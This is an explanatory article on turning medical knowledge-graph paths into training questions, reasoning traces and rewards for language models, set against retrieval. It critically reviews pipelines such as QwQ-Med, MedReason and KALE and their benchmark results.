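# Knowledge graph paths as supervision for step-by-step reasoning in language models, compared with retrieval

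## Knowledge graphs, step-by-step reasoning and two ways to combine them

A knowledge graph stores facts as a network whose nodes are entities, such as people, cities, diseases or drugs, and whose links are named relations between them. A large language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to predict the next word. It can answer questions on almost any subject, usually well but sometimes with invented facts. There are two main ways to combine them. Researchers can train the model on material made from the graph, so that the graph's facts end up in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Or they can leave the weights unchanged and look up facts in the graph for each question.

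### Triples, paths and hops

The unit of a knowledge graph is the triple: a head entity, a relation and a tail entity, as in (Paris, capital of, France). A path is a chain of triples in which each one starts where the last one ended. Dedhia, Kansal and Jha (2025), in *Bottom-up Domain-specific Superintelligence*, number the entities on a path from zero, so that triple number $i$ links entity $h_{i-1}$ to entity $h_i$ through the relation $r_i$. Every triple on the path counts as one hop, and a path of $N$ hops therefore runs through $N+1$ entities. The three researchers work at Princeton University, mostly on medical questions, and one of their examples is short enough to keep in mind throughout:

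diabetes mellitus → predisposes to → kidney disease → causes → anaemia

This path has two hops and three entities. Neither triple alone connects diabetes with anaemia, but someone who knows both triples can conclude that a patient with diabetes has a higher risk of anaemia, and can explain why. Because "predisposes to" is weaker than "causes", the chain supports only a raised risk.

Medicine is convenient for trying this because large collections of curated medical facts already exist. The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), published by the US National Library of Medicine, merges terms from many medical vocabularies, so "heart attack", "MI" and "myocardial infarction" all map to one concept. The May 2026 release holds about 3.53 million concepts from 195 source vocabularies, according to NLM Technical Bulletin's *UMLS 2026AA Release Available* (2026).

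The Princeton results "on UMLS" use a much smaller graph than the full UMLS. It comes from *QA-GNN* (2021), a system that answers questions with a language model and a graph together. The graph joins part of the UMLS to DrugBank, a database of drugs, and has 9,958 nodes and 44,561 links. That is fewer than 0.3% as many nodes as the full UMLS has concepts.

*Building a knowledge graph to enable precision medicine* (Chandak, Huang and Zitnik, 2023) describes PrimeKG, a larger medical graph built from 20 sources. It has 129,375 nodes and 4,050,249 relationships, and it covers 17,080 diseases along with drugs, proteins and symptoms. Chandak and colleagues had to decide what counts as one entity, as anyone building such a graph must. For autism, they found 192 subtypes in the UMLS, 37 in the disease vocabulary MONDO and 6 entries in Orphanet, another disease vocabulary. A path in one medical graph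 may therefore have no counterpart in another.

For general facts, researchers mostly use Freebase and Wikidata. Metaweb, which Google later bought, opened Freebase to the public in 2007. By January 2014, Freebase held roughly 44 million topics and 2.4 billion facts. Google took it offline in 2016, but research benchmarks still use fixed extracts of it, so their facts are now at least a decade old. Wikidata is a free graph that volunteers and automated programs edit under the Wikimedia Foundation. It started in 2012 and had more than 123 million entries in October 2026.

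### How a language model learns to reason in steps

Many current models write step-by-step text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. Two kinds of further training shape its content.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on questions paired with example traces and answers, raising the probability it gives to each successive word of the trace and answer. After training on thousands of these examples, which someone has to supply, the model produces similar traces for new questions.

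Reinforcement learning trains a model without giving it examples to copy. The model writes several attempts at a question, a program gives each attempt a score (the reward), and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. A popular variant, GRPO, compares each attempt's reward with the rewards of the other attempts at the same question.

The program can score only the final answer, which gives an outcome reward, or the steps before it, which gives a process reward. Suppose a model correctly answers "anaemia" for a diabetic patient, but gets there by reasoning, wrongly, that insulin destroys red blood cells. It would receive the full outcome reward. A process reward could be reduced for the bad step, provided that a person or a program can identify the error.

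The best-known evidence that this matters comes from mathematics. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) had people mark each step of 75,000 model-written solutions to 12,000 problems as positive, negative or neutral, producing about 800,000 labels. They trained one scoring model on those labels and another only on whether final answers were right. Each scorer then picked the best of many attempts at a problem. On questions from recent American school exams in maths and science, with 100 attempts to choose from, the scorer trained on step labels picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the one trained on final answers.

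Lightman and colleagues note, however, that an earlier comparison on grade-school maths found similar final accuracy either way. They also used their scorers only to rank finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. Reinforcement learning would use the scores for training, which is a harder test of a reward because the model can learn to raise its scores without improving its solutions.

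### One path, three uses

For the question "Which blood disorder does long-standing diabetes make more likely, and why?", the path from diabetes through kidney disease to anaemia contains both the answer and the reason. Kidney disease does not appear in the question. The same path can help a language model in three different ways.

The simplest way to combine them is to put the graph's facts in the prompt. A program searches the graph, finds the two triples and places them as text above the question for the model to use in its answer. This is graph retrieval, a form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Text retrieval would instead fetch a passage from, say, a textbook chapter on kidney failure. Neither method changes the model's weights, so without the retrieved text the model can use only what it learned in training.

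Alternatively, the path can be turned into a training trace. Another language model is given the path and writes the question, followed by reasoning such as "The patient has had diabetes for years, which often damages the kidneys. Damaged kidneys make too little erythropoietin, the hormone that prompts the body to produce red blood cells, so anaemia is the likely result." Dedhia and colleagues use supervised fine-tuning to train a model on many such traces. After training, the model is given only the question. Erythropoietin is not on the path. Including it is medically correct and improves the explanation, but a trace-writing model that adds such links from memory can also add false ones.

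The path can also be used to score the model's reasoning. In *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, Kansal and Jha (2026) do this during reinforcement learning without showing the model the path. The model writes its own trace, and a program calculates a path-alignment reward by counting how many of the path's entities appear in it. If the path links diabetes, kidney disease and anaemia, a trace that mentions all three covers the whole path. Another trace might say that diabetic patients often take metformin, metformin can lower vitamin B12, and a lack of B12 can cause anaemia. Doctors would recognise that chain too, but it covers only two of the three entities. The reward measures agreement with one stored path, which usually accompanies sound reasoning but is not the same thing.

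Training requires the graph only before the model goes into service, so a company could delete its copy after that, whereas retrieval requires the graph for every question.

### Why steps are hard to mark outside mathematics

Process supervision has spread slowly because it takes so much human labeling, as the 800,000 labels in the OpenAI study show. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes human marking of steps as high in fidelity but resource-intensive and limited in scale, and *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) largely agrees. Clinicians would presumably have to mark medical traces, and their time is more expensive than most people's.

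Work in mathematics and programming can often be checked automatically. A computer can check every line of a proof written in the language Lean, and *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean to get step labels for proofs in ordinary prose. Programmers can run code against tests. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, point out that creative writing, open-ended question answering and complicated interactions with software often have no such check. A second language model can act as judge there, but its score is a proxy for what people want, and human review gets more expensive as traces grow longer.

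A cheaper method needs neither markers nor a proof checker. The model completes a half-finished solution many times, and the latest step is labelled by how often the completions reach the right answer. This would work on multiple-choice medical questions, which have known answers, but the label measures the model's own success rate from that point on, not whether the step is true. With four options, a model that has just written something false about the kidneys will still choose the right answer about a quarter of the time by luck, and more often if it recognises the answer in some other way.

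Kansal and Jha base their case on the fact that a graph path provides a reference from outside the model. The chain of facts behind each question is already recorded, so comparing a trace with it takes very little compute, and a program can do it millions of times. They describe the resulting supervision as verifiable, but in a weaker sense than in Lean, where a proof checker rejects invalid steps. Counting entities shows that a trace mentions the expected things, but not whether it relates them correctly.

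Path supervision still depends on expert labour, which goes into building the graph. Chandak and colleagues write that disease graphs are hard to scale partly because earlier ones took manual work and costly expert input. Path supervision can use that work repeatedly in fields where it has already been done.

### From walking graphs to training language models

Learning from graph paths predates today's language models. *DeepPath* (Xiong, Hoang and Wang, 2017) trained a small neural network to travel between two entities by choosing one relation at a time. The network was given its destination from the start, and its reward favoured reaching the target, taking few steps, and finding routes unlike the ones it already had. MINERVA, the agent in *Go for a Walk and Arrive at the Answer* (Das, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2017), received only a starting entity and the relation in question. It earned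 a pure outcome reward, 1 for finishing on the right node and 0 otherwise. To find who shared Malala Yousafzai's Nobel Peace Prize, an agent of this sort can walk from her to the 2014 prize and on to Kailash Satyarthi. Both systems produced paths through a graph without written explanations. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced RAG, which joined a text-writing model to a searchable index of Wikipedia. Graph paths became training data for language models later. An early case is *Triggering Multi-Hop Reasoning for Question Answering in Language Models using Soft Prompts* (2023), which used random walks over a graph to train T5, a family of Google language models, because models that had memorised many single facts still struggled to combine two of them. Two-hop answers improved substantially. Dedhia and colleagues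 followed in 2025 with 24,000 medical questions and full reasoning traces, and Kansal and Jha added the path-alignment reward in January 2026.

### Facts in the weights and facts on demand

Facts can be stored in a model's weights, which Lewis and colleagues called parametric memory, or in an index that the model can search, which they called non-parametric memory. Their index held Wikipedia as of December 2018, split into 21 million passages of 100 words. With it, a text generator with 400 million parameters gave exactly the right answer to 44.5% of the questions in Natural Questions, a standard test. The best version of T5 in their comparison, which had 11 billion parameters and no index, scored 36.6%. Those models are now very old, and the gap in size and accuracy is specific to their time, but the distinction still holds and researchers still use the names.

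If the editors of a medical graph withdraw the triple (kidney disease, causes, anaemia), a retrieval system reflects the change at the next question, because the triple no longer reaches the prompt. A model that learned a path containing the triple in training keeps it until it is retrained, and nobody can identify which weights hold it. Readers can also trace a retrieved triple to its source, whereas a trained model's explanation may follow a graph path word for word without any record of where it came from. However, the trained model needs no search or extra prompt text when it answers. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) lists added storage and inference, the computing work of producing each answer, among the drawbacks of retrieval.

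Most systems draw on both memories. Lewis and colleagues' system correctly answered 11.8% of the Natural Questions items for which no retrieved passage contained the right answer, and those answers must have come largely from its weights. For the same reason, a retrieval system may still assert a fact after its triple is deleted from the graph. Facts can also move from one memory to the other. *From Lookups to Lessons* describes a method in which a model is given retrieved evidence during training and a separate add-on memory learns to reproduce the evidence's effect on the model's predictions, so that later questions need no lookup.

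A model can have both triples about diabetes, kidney disease and anaemia in its weights, or both in its prompt, and still fail to combine them. Dedhia and colleagues train on whole paths in the hope that the model will learn both the facts and how to combine them, and then chain together triples that it never saw side by side. Retrieval can provide a complete chain, but only if the search finds every link. If it returns the triple about diabetes and misses the one about anaemia, the model has to supply the missing triple from memory.

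## Turning graph paths into questions and reasoning traces

Dedhia and colleagues produced their 24,000 medical training questions automatically. A program picked the paths from the graph, and language models wrote and checked every question and trace. The researchers wanted each question to have one correct answer and a controllable number of reasoning steps, and the set to cover the graph instead of clustering around a few popular nodes.

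### Choosing a path

Coverage comes first. Common symptoms have far more links than rare diseases, so a program that wandered at random would keep running into them. To counter this, the program counts how often each node has appeared on an accepted path. If that count is $f_i$ for node $i$, the chance of starting the next path there is

$$p_i = \frac{1/(f_i+1)}{\sum_j 1/(f_j+1)}$$

The 1 added to each count prevents division by zero for unused nodes. Suppose the graph had only three nodes, used 0, 1 and 3 times so far. Their weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/4, which add up to 1.75, and dividing each weight by that total gives probabilities of 0.571, 0.286 and 0.143. The unused node is four times as likely to be drawn as the one used three times, which still has about a one in seven chance.

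The count rises for every node on the path, but only if the question passes all the later checks. A node whose questions keep failing therefore keeps its high weight and gets more attempts.

The program next draws a path length of one, two or three hops with equal probability. At each node it lists the outgoing links, removes any that lead back to a node already on the path, and follows one of the rest at random. It ignores links such as "is a subtype of", because questions about them would test knowledge of how the UMLS classifies terms. The correction for popularity applies only to the starting node, so well-connected nodes still appear often in the middle and at the end of paths. Coverage also depends on what the graph contains. Of the 24,000 questions, 6,646 involve skin diseases and only 1,064 involve ear diseases, although one question can count towards several categories.

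### Writing the question and the trace

Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap Google model, writes an exam question from the path, linking its first entity to its last. According to the prompt, the question must include a short patient story and four options with one clearly correct answer, and must not mention the relationship directly. For the path from diabetes through kidney disease to anaemia, the question might describe a tired man with a twenty-year history of diabetes and ask what his blood count will probably show. A filter then discards questions that are incomplete or badly formatted, or whose wrong options nearly duplicate each other or the right one.

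A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, writes the trace. Its prompt includes the question, the options and the full path, with instructions to explain every step without mentioning that any context was given. The trace then reads as if the case had been solved without help, as the trained model will have to do.

These traces average about 1,100 tokens (words or parts of words), while the paths behind them have at most three triples, so most of the content has to come from Gemini's own medical knowledge. One published example starts from a single triple, (aripiprazole, may treat, schizophrenia). The question describes a man who stopped an earlier medicine because it made him feel "like a zombie", and asks which drug would treat him with the least risk of movement problems and weight gain. The trace compares the side effects of aripiprazole with those of haloperidol, clozapine and risperidone, none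 of which are in the triple. The comparison is clinically reasonable, but a model trained on it learns from Gemini as well as from the graph, which makes it harder to credit the graph with any improvement.

### Two graders

Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, then grade the finished item. Each receives the question, answer, trace and path and outputs yes or no, and the program keeps the item only if both outputs are yes. Requiring agreement guards against the quirks of a single model, although Gemini also wrote the question. If an item fails, the program draws a new start node and path, and it repeats the process until it has 24,000 items.

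Dedhia and colleagues say the graders check that the path supports every claim in the trace, a test the aripiprazole trace could not pass. Under the looser prompt they print, the graders judge whether the question and answer are medically accurate and follow the source, and whether the explanation follows from the source to the correct answer. A pass therefore means roughly that two language models found nothing wrong.

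Quite a lot can get through. This three-hop path produced one of the published training examples:

Au-Kline syndrome → maybe cause → drooping eyelids ← maybe cause ← Turner syndrome → maybe cause → cubitus valgus

Both syndromes are genetic conditions, and cubitus valgus is an unusually wide angle at the elbow. The middle link runs backwards, so the program could evidently follow arrows in reverse. The path therefore connects two syndromes that can cause the same symptom, one of which can also affect the elbows, rather than forming a chain of causes. The question describes a girl with drooping eyelids and asks what else a doctor would be most likely to find. Two of the four options are typical signs of Turner syndrome: the wide elbow angle, and a webbed neck with short stature. The answer given in the trace is the elbow angle, on the grounds that it is more common, but the percentages cited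 for this appear nowhere on the path. The trace also omits Au-Kline syndrome, where the path began.

### Why training paths stop at three hops

Dedhia and colleagues limited walks to three hops because they found that longer ones often crossed weak or meaningless relations, which made the questions less coherent and less often correct. They report this as an observation, without failure rates by length.

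It is plausible, though, because many links in the graph mean only that one thing may cause another. If each such link held for half of patients, independently of the others, a chain of three would hold for one patient in eight and a chain of five for one in thirty-two. Also, when the researchers sampled 100,000 pairs of nodes, most were about four hops apart, so a walk of four or five hops can end almost anywhere in medicine. They kept the few longer paths that did make sense and used them for testing.

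### Starting from the question instead

Three months earlier, in April, *MedReason* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) had worked in the opposite direction, starting from 55,071 existing medical questions and their known answers, drawn from seven collections. It searched PrimeKG for paths connecting each question to its answer. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, handled the language processing at every stage.

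It first lists the medical entities in the question and in the answer. A program then looks for each one in the graph, taking a node with the same name if there is one. Otherwise it compares embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a phrase, and accepts the closest node if the similarity is above 0.85. If no node is close enough, GPT-4o chooses from the nearest candidates or rejects them all. Some matches lose detail. For example, "bilateral optic disc swelling", which can be a sign of raised pressure in the skull, became "abnormality of the optic disc".

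The program next finds the shortest paths between each question entity and each answer entity, and GPT-4o keeps the paths that seem most relevant, up to three per pair. In one case the question mentions difficulty walking and the answer is medulloblastoma, a brain tumour. The path between them runs through ataxia, a loss of coordination.

GPT-4o then receives the question, the paths and the correct answer, and writes the trace. It is instructed to write as if it had found the paths itself, and to ignore them if none seems relevant or correct. Some traces may therefore not use the graph at all, and Wu and colleagues do not report how many.

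As a final check, GPT-4o answers each question using the trace, and the item is kept only if the answer is right. About 9,300 questions had already dropped out because the question or answer contained no usable entity, as when the answer is just a number. The final check reduced the remaining 45,725 to 32,682. It kept 94% of the items from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, but only 51% of those from PubMedQA, which asks about the findings of research papers, probably because a general medical graph contains little about the result of one particular study. The process cost about $3,600 in model fees, or roughly 11 cents for each item kept.

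Like an outcome reward, this check depends only on the final answer. Because the requested format ends with a conclusion stating the answer, the check probably catches mainly traces that argue for a different answer. Filtering seems to help a little. An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 55.0% on medical tests after training on the filtered data, compared with 53.9% after training on the unfiltered data. But a model trained on the data still makes errors. In one published response, it correctly recommends dapagliflozin for a patient with diabetes but assigns dapagliflozin, semaglutide and sitagliptin to the wrong drug classes.

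Doctors from seven specialties also compared these traces with ones that GPT-4o had written without a graph for an earlier medical model, HuatuoGPT-o1. The comparison covered more than 25 questions per specialty, and doctors in all seven preferred the graph-guided traces, unanimously in gastroenterology. This is better evidence about the traces than the automatic check, although a preferred trace can still contain errors.

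### What each direction gains and loses

The answers to existing questions do not depend on the graph, so a false triple may introduce an error into the trace but leaves the answer correct. If the question is generated from a path, a false triple can produce a wrong answer, which the model then learns. Existing questions also reflect what examiners and researchers thought worth asking.

Exam questions are limited in number, examiners neglect some subjects, and nobody controls how many steps each question needs. A program that starts from graph paths can set the path length, cover any part of the graph, and make as many questions as there are usable paths. It also records the intended chain of facts for each question, which Kansal and Jha later needed for their path-alignment reward.

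Searching for a path after the fact has a less obvious weakness, which is that the shortest connection may not be the explanation. The program is given both ends and looks for the shortest path between them, a rule Wu and colleagues chose to keep the reasoning concise. If the graph contained a direct triple (diabetes, associated with, anaemia), the search would return that and leave out the kidneys. Starting from a path avoids this because the chain is fixed in advance, but it is then difficult to invent a patient whose case requires the whole chain. The Au-Kline question shows how that can fail.

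### Pruning the paths

In *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience*, Stephen and Jha (2026) try to remove bad paths before any model writes a question. Their graph comes from a single neuroscience textbook and has 9,187 nodes and 19,755 triples. Their program searches it for paths of one to five hops using depth-first search, which follows one chain as far as allowed, then backs up and tries the next branch.

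The number of paths grows quickly with length. The graph has about 2.15 triples per node. If every node had exactly that many outgoing links, each start would have about two one-hop paths and about 46 five-hop paths, ignoring repeated nodes. Three rules thin them out:

- The program penalises paths through the 1% of nodes with the most links, about 92 nodes. A path through something as general as "brain" can join two things that have little to do with each other.
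- It gives less weight to vague relations such as "associated with", "located in" and "part of", which say little about what causes what.
- It drops any path of two or more hops whose ends already have a direct link, because a model could answer by recalling that one link.

Under the last rule, a direct triple between diabetes and anaemia would eliminate the path through kidney disease. That makes sense for a test of multi-step reasoning, but when the goal is teaching, the rule discards the path that contains the explanation because a vaguer triple connects the same two entities.

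Stephen and Jha do not compare training with and without these rules, so the separate effect of each rule is unknown. Nodes with many outgoing links remained a problem, and the most frequent error they saw in their trained model was following the wrong link from such a node. The final set has 13,919 one-hop questions, 30,000 two-hop questions and 1,000 each for three, four and five hops. Even with pruning, they trained only on the one- and two-hop questions and used the longer ones for testing.

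Downweighting vague relations also works only if the graph has enough precise ones. *Repair Before Reinforce* (Fonseka and Jha, 2026), a Princeton paper from a few months later, uses a diabetes graph in which "associated with" accounts for 63% of all triples.

### Adding context from the source text

Fonseka and Jha give the question-writing model more context, because a triple alone omits the circumstances in which it was stated. Their two graphs, one for diabetes and one for gastroparesis (slow emptying of the stomach), come from biomedical texts. Each triple keeps the identifier of the text chunk that produced it, so a program can collect the other triples from the same chunk as possible context for each main triple.

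To decide which candidate triples to keep, the program turns each triple into an embedding with SapBERT, a language model for biomedical terms. It then measures the cosine similarity between the main triple and each candidate, which is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The main text gives a minimum similarity of 0.65, but the appendix gives 0.65 for gastroparesis and 0.60 for diabetes.

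Fonseka and Jha chose these values by giving the context triples to a model without any special training and asking it one-hop questions. For gastroparesis, the model's accuracy peaked at 92.2% with a minimum of 0.65. Accuracy was 87.5% at 0.80 and 85.8% at 0.40, which lets in more loosely related triples. At 0.65, main triples have an average of about two context triples left from 3.6 candidates, and 677 of the 6,018 main triples have none.

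For the main triple (hyperglycaemia, cause of, gastroparesis), the program kept two other triples, which name obesity and polyneuropathy, a form of nerve damage, as causes of gastroparesis. The question-writing model can use these facts to add detail to the patient's story or to create tempting wrong options, but the correct answer must follow from the main triple. Using them as wrong options can be risky, because if a question asked for a cause of gastroparesis, "obesity" would also be correct according to the graph.

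The triples also overstate the source passage, which describes obesity as a predictor of symptoms and polyneuropathy as a predictor and risk factor. The extraction turned both into causes. Context taken from the same chunk can repeat that extraction's mistakes. Even so, models trained on the versions with context scored about 1.5 to 4 percentage points higher on three- to five-hop questions.

Fonseka and Jha also tightened other parts of the pipeline. Their prompt for longer paths rules out questions that a single direct link could answer. They spread the correct answers evenly over A, B, C and D, so that a model cannot gain by favouring one letter. Neither of their graders wrote the questions, though both come from the Qwen family. When a one-hop question fails a check, their pipeline keeps writing new ones from the same triple until one passes. The original pipeline moved on to a new path,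 which could leave out difficult facts. To keep a few common patterns from dominating the two-hop training paths, they favour rare combinations of relations, with a weight proportional to $1/\text{freq}(r_1, r_2)$, where $\text{freq}(r_1, r_2)$ is how often relation $r_1$ is followed by $r_2$.

Some faulty items passed both graders. After the first round of training, another language model reviewed the 732 one-hop validation questions, out of nearly 24,000, that the four trained models had answered wrongly. It attributed 96 of the errors to a faulty triple and 219 to a faulty question, so about 43% of these apparent mistakes came from faulty items. Nobody reviewed the questions that the models answered as expected, and a model can learn the expected answer even when the item is faulty, so the total number of faulty items is unknown.

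### Building ICD-Bench

Dedhia and colleagues also used their pipeline to make a test, ICD-Bench, named after the International Classification of Diseases, the World Health Organization's catalogue of health conditions. A language model first assigned the graph's nodes to 15 categories from that catalogue, such as diseases of the eye or the respiratory system, wherever it found a strong fit. A node could belong to several categories. For each question, the program picked a category, a start node within it and a path length. The walk, question writing and checks then followed the same procedure as for the training data.

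Each category has 245 questions: 100 with two hops, 100 with three, 30 with four and 15 with five. The total is 3,675, and because the categories are equal in size, skin disease is not overrepresented as it is in the training set. Dedhia and colleagues left out one-hop questions because those mostly test recall. Results for the longest paths come from few questions, 450 with four hops and 225 with five across all categories.

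To keep the test separate from the training data, they removed every training question that used exactly the same path as a test question. They also removed training questions whose wording overlapped too much with a test question, using a threshold of 18 consecutive words. They deliberately allowed partial overlap between paths, to test whether the model can combine triples from separate training questions. For example, if a test path runs from diabetes through kidney disease to anaemia, both triples may have appeared in training, but in different questions.

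ICD-Bench therefore draws on the same graph as the training questions. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the benchmark's questions too, and made some of the same mistakes. For example, one path runs from a rare lung disease through pulmonary hypertension (high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs) to nitric oxide as the treatment, but nitric oxide is not among the four options. The correct answer is sildenafil, a different drug that widens the same arteries.

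## Fine-tuning a model on path-based traces

Supervised fine-tuning on graph-based questions uses the same objective as a language model's original training, which is to predict the next token. For a question $x$ and a target text $y$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)}\sum_{j=1}^{|y|}\log p_\theta(y_j \mid x,\, y_{<j})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $|y|$ for the number of tokens in the target, and $y_{<j}$ for everything in the target before token $j$. If the next token in a trace is "kidney" and the model gives it a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss. At a probability of 0.05 it adds 3.0. Training changes the weights to bring the total down.

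In Dedhia and colleagues' setup, $x$ is the question with its four options, and $y$ is Gemini's trace followed by the answer. The loss is computed only on $y$, and the training text does not include the path. At test time the model gets only a new question and its options, and must generate the trace and the answer from the knowledge stored in its weights.

The loss also gives every token in a trace the same weight. Many of Gemini's traces open with a phrase like "Okay, let's break this down", and those words count as much as the names of diseases. Fonseka and Jha warn that fine-tuning can strongly affect a model's format and style, while its factual knowledge remains hard to update. A high overall score therefore does not show that the model has learned every triple.

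### Three models with equal compute

Dedhia and colleagues started from QwQ-32B, an open-weight, 32-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had already trained to reason with reinforcement learning. They used LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Each run took about 20 hours on eight H100 GPUs.

| Model | Path lengths in training | Questions | Passes through the data |
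|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-Med-1 | one hop | 8,000 | 24 |
| QwQ-Med-2 | one and two hops | 16,000 | 12 |
| QwQ-Med-3 | one, two and three hops | 24,000 | 8 |

Every model therefore processed 192,000 examples, counting repeats. This keeps the compute roughly equal, but from row to row the paths get longer, the number of questions grows, and each question is repeated less often. If QwQ-Med-3 outperforms QwQ-Med-1, any of these changes could be the reason.

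QwQ-Med-3 scored highest on ICD-Bench in most of the 15 disease categories, although QwQ-Med-2 roughly matched it in some. The fine-tuned models beat two open reasoning models by 10–20%: the original QwQ and a version of Alibaba's Qwen trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

These scores depend on how much the models are allowed to write. In one setting, a model answers each question up to 16 times and the most common answer counts. In another, the program also keeps the model from ending its trace by inserting a phrase such as "hmm, let's double check". QwQ-Med-2 and QwQ-Med-3 gained more from voting than from double-checking, while QwQ-Med-1 gained about equally from both. Dedhia and colleagues suggest that a diagnosis depends heavily on the diseases considered at the start, so a fresh attempt helps more than rechecking the old one.

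In mid-2025, QwQ-Med-3 also beat OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 15 categories, though both companies have since released much stronger models. The comparison was uneven even then, because o3 and Gemini got one answer per question, while the open models could use a vote over several answers. Gemini and o3 came closest on common conditions such as cancers and heart disease, and fell further behind on congenital abnormalities and disorders of the nervous system, which ordinary text covers less well. This pattern is roughly what one would expect if the graph had filled gaps in QwQ's knowledge.

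Two differences may explain how QwQ-Med-3 could beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote its training traces. Gemini had the path in its prompt when it wrote the traces, but only the question when it took the test. QwQ-Med-3 had also trained on 24,000 questions from the pipeline that produced the test, so it had many chances to learn which kinds of answer are marked correct in that pipeline.

### Longer paths or more of the graph

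Dedhia and colleagues trained four more models, again with equal compute, to separate the effect of path length from that of graph coverage. The first used 8,000 one-hop questions, the second 8,000 three-hop questions, and the third 8,000 questions split evenly among one, two and three hops. The fourth used all 24,000 questions.

Training on three-hop instead of one-hop questions substantially improved performance on ICD-Bench. Training on an even mix of path lengths improved it further. Tripling the size of that mix also helped, but less than the switch from one-hop to three-hop questions. The best mixture depended on question difficulty. The model trained only on three-hop paths beat the mixed model on the hardest questions but did slightly worse than the one-hop model on the easiest.

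Moving from one-hop to three-hop questions can increase the number of facts in the training set as well as the depth of reasoning. The paper describes diversity as held constant, but only the number of questions stays the same. A set of 8,000 one-hop questions can contain at most 8,000 different triples, or 18% of the graph's 44,561 links, whereas 8,000 three-hop questions can contain up to 24,000, or 54%. The three-hop model may have done better partly because it was trained on more facts. That can't fully explain the results, since the model trained on the mixed set did better still with only about 16,000 triples. A cleaner test would train both models on the same triples, giving one model separate questions and the other the triples joined into paths.

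### Facts recalled but not combined

A model can get a question wrong because it lacks a fact or because it fails to combine the facts it has. Dedhia and colleagues tried to distinguish these causes by having another language model check whether the trace stated each hop on the question's path. They call the share of hops stated "recall" and compare it with the share of questions answered correctly.

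On two-hop and some three-hop questions, the original QwQ stated a fair number of the hops but chose the right answer much less often. Both figures dropped sharply on questions with four or five hops. The fine-tuned models did better on both measures at every length but still missed facts in some categories, notably drugs and hormones.

One published example of this failure is a question about which blood-vessel abnormality to suspect in the brain of a 14-year-old boy. He has rectal bleeding, hamartomatous polyps (benign overgrowths of normal tissue) in his colon, and small dilated blood vessels on his lips and in his nose. QwQ first identified hereditary haemorrhagic telangiectasia (HHT) as a cause of such vessels on the lips and nose and of arteriovenous malformations (direct connections between arteries and veins) in the brain, which were the correct answer. It then rejected HHT because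 the disease does not cause hamartomatous polyps, and chose a different answer after 1,923 tokens. QwQ-Med-3 reached the correct answer in 820 tokens.

QwQ's objection was a good one, though, because HHT alone does not explain the polyps. Some mutations in the SMAD4 gene cause HHT and juvenile polyposis together, which would account for all the findings, but neither response mentions this. QwQ-Med-3 was more decisive than QwQ and called the whole combination "highly suggestive" of HHT, which was enough to get this question right.

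Lv, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the same gap outside medicine and call it "known&incorrect" in *KALE*. After ordinary fine-tuning, a model may still hold the relevant fact but answer wrongly. In their example, Mistral 7B, a small open model, holds the fact that the Sun's true colour is white but answers a question about it wrongly after fine-tuning.

Their remedy also starts from graph paths. A program searches Wikidata for paths from the entities in a question to those in its answer, and GPT-4o turns the paths into a short explanation. The model does not learn to write this explanation. During training, a fixed copy of the model gets the explanation in its prompt, and the model being trained gets only the question. The loss is

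$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, q)\big]$$

where $p_\theta$ is the trained model's distribution over the next token, $q$ is the fixed copy's distribution, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two are. The model thus learns to answer as if it had just read the explanation. Across eight tests and six models, accuracy was on average 4.18% higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning that copies only the finished text may therefore leave some of a path's value unused.

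### Exams from outside the graph

ICD-Bench is a same-graph test, so questions that were not made from the graph are a better check of what QwQ-Med-3 learned. Dedhia and colleagues tested the model on four established sets of such questions: MedQA, which follows the style of the US medical licensing exam; MedMCQA, from Indian medical entrance exams; PubMedQA; and the medical subjects of MMLU, a broad exam collection. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

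| Test | QwQ, one answer | QwQ-Med-3, one answer | QwQ, voting | QwQ-Med-3, voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 85.62 | 82.72 | 87.09 | 85.39 |
| PubMedQA | 71.00 | 76.00 | 78.02 | 78.19 |
| MedMCQA | 69.26 | 71.03 | 71.62 | 73.25 |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 90.46 | 90.64 | 91.33 | 92.90 |

With one answer per question, fine-tuning lowered accuracy on MedQA by 2.9 percentage points and raised it on PubMedQA by 5. These changes amount to only 37 of 1,273 questions on MedQA and 25 of 500 on PubMedQA. With voting, the MedQA loss shrinks to 1.7 points and the PubMedQA gain almost disappears. The MedMCQA gain barely changes, and the small MMLU gain grows.

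On PubMedQA, voting alone raised the original QwQ's score by 7 points, to nearly that of the fine-tuned model. QwQ evidently could answer those questions, but inconsistently. Fine-tuning seems to have made its single answers more consistent, which is useful but different from teaching it new medical knowledge from the graph.

MedQA is the test on which the model got worse, even though its questions, with a patient story and a list of options, are the most like the training questions. Dedhia and colleagues argue that the outside tests mainly measure recall, whereas their training teaches a model to combine facts. That could explain a small gain, but not a loss. Fine-tuning may have disturbed knowledge the model already had. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues tested five models from Meta's Llama families on factual questions without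 reference material, and found that models fine-tuned on 1,920 examples did up to 14% worse than models fine-tuned on only 240. Chance may also account for part of the 37-question difference on MedQA.

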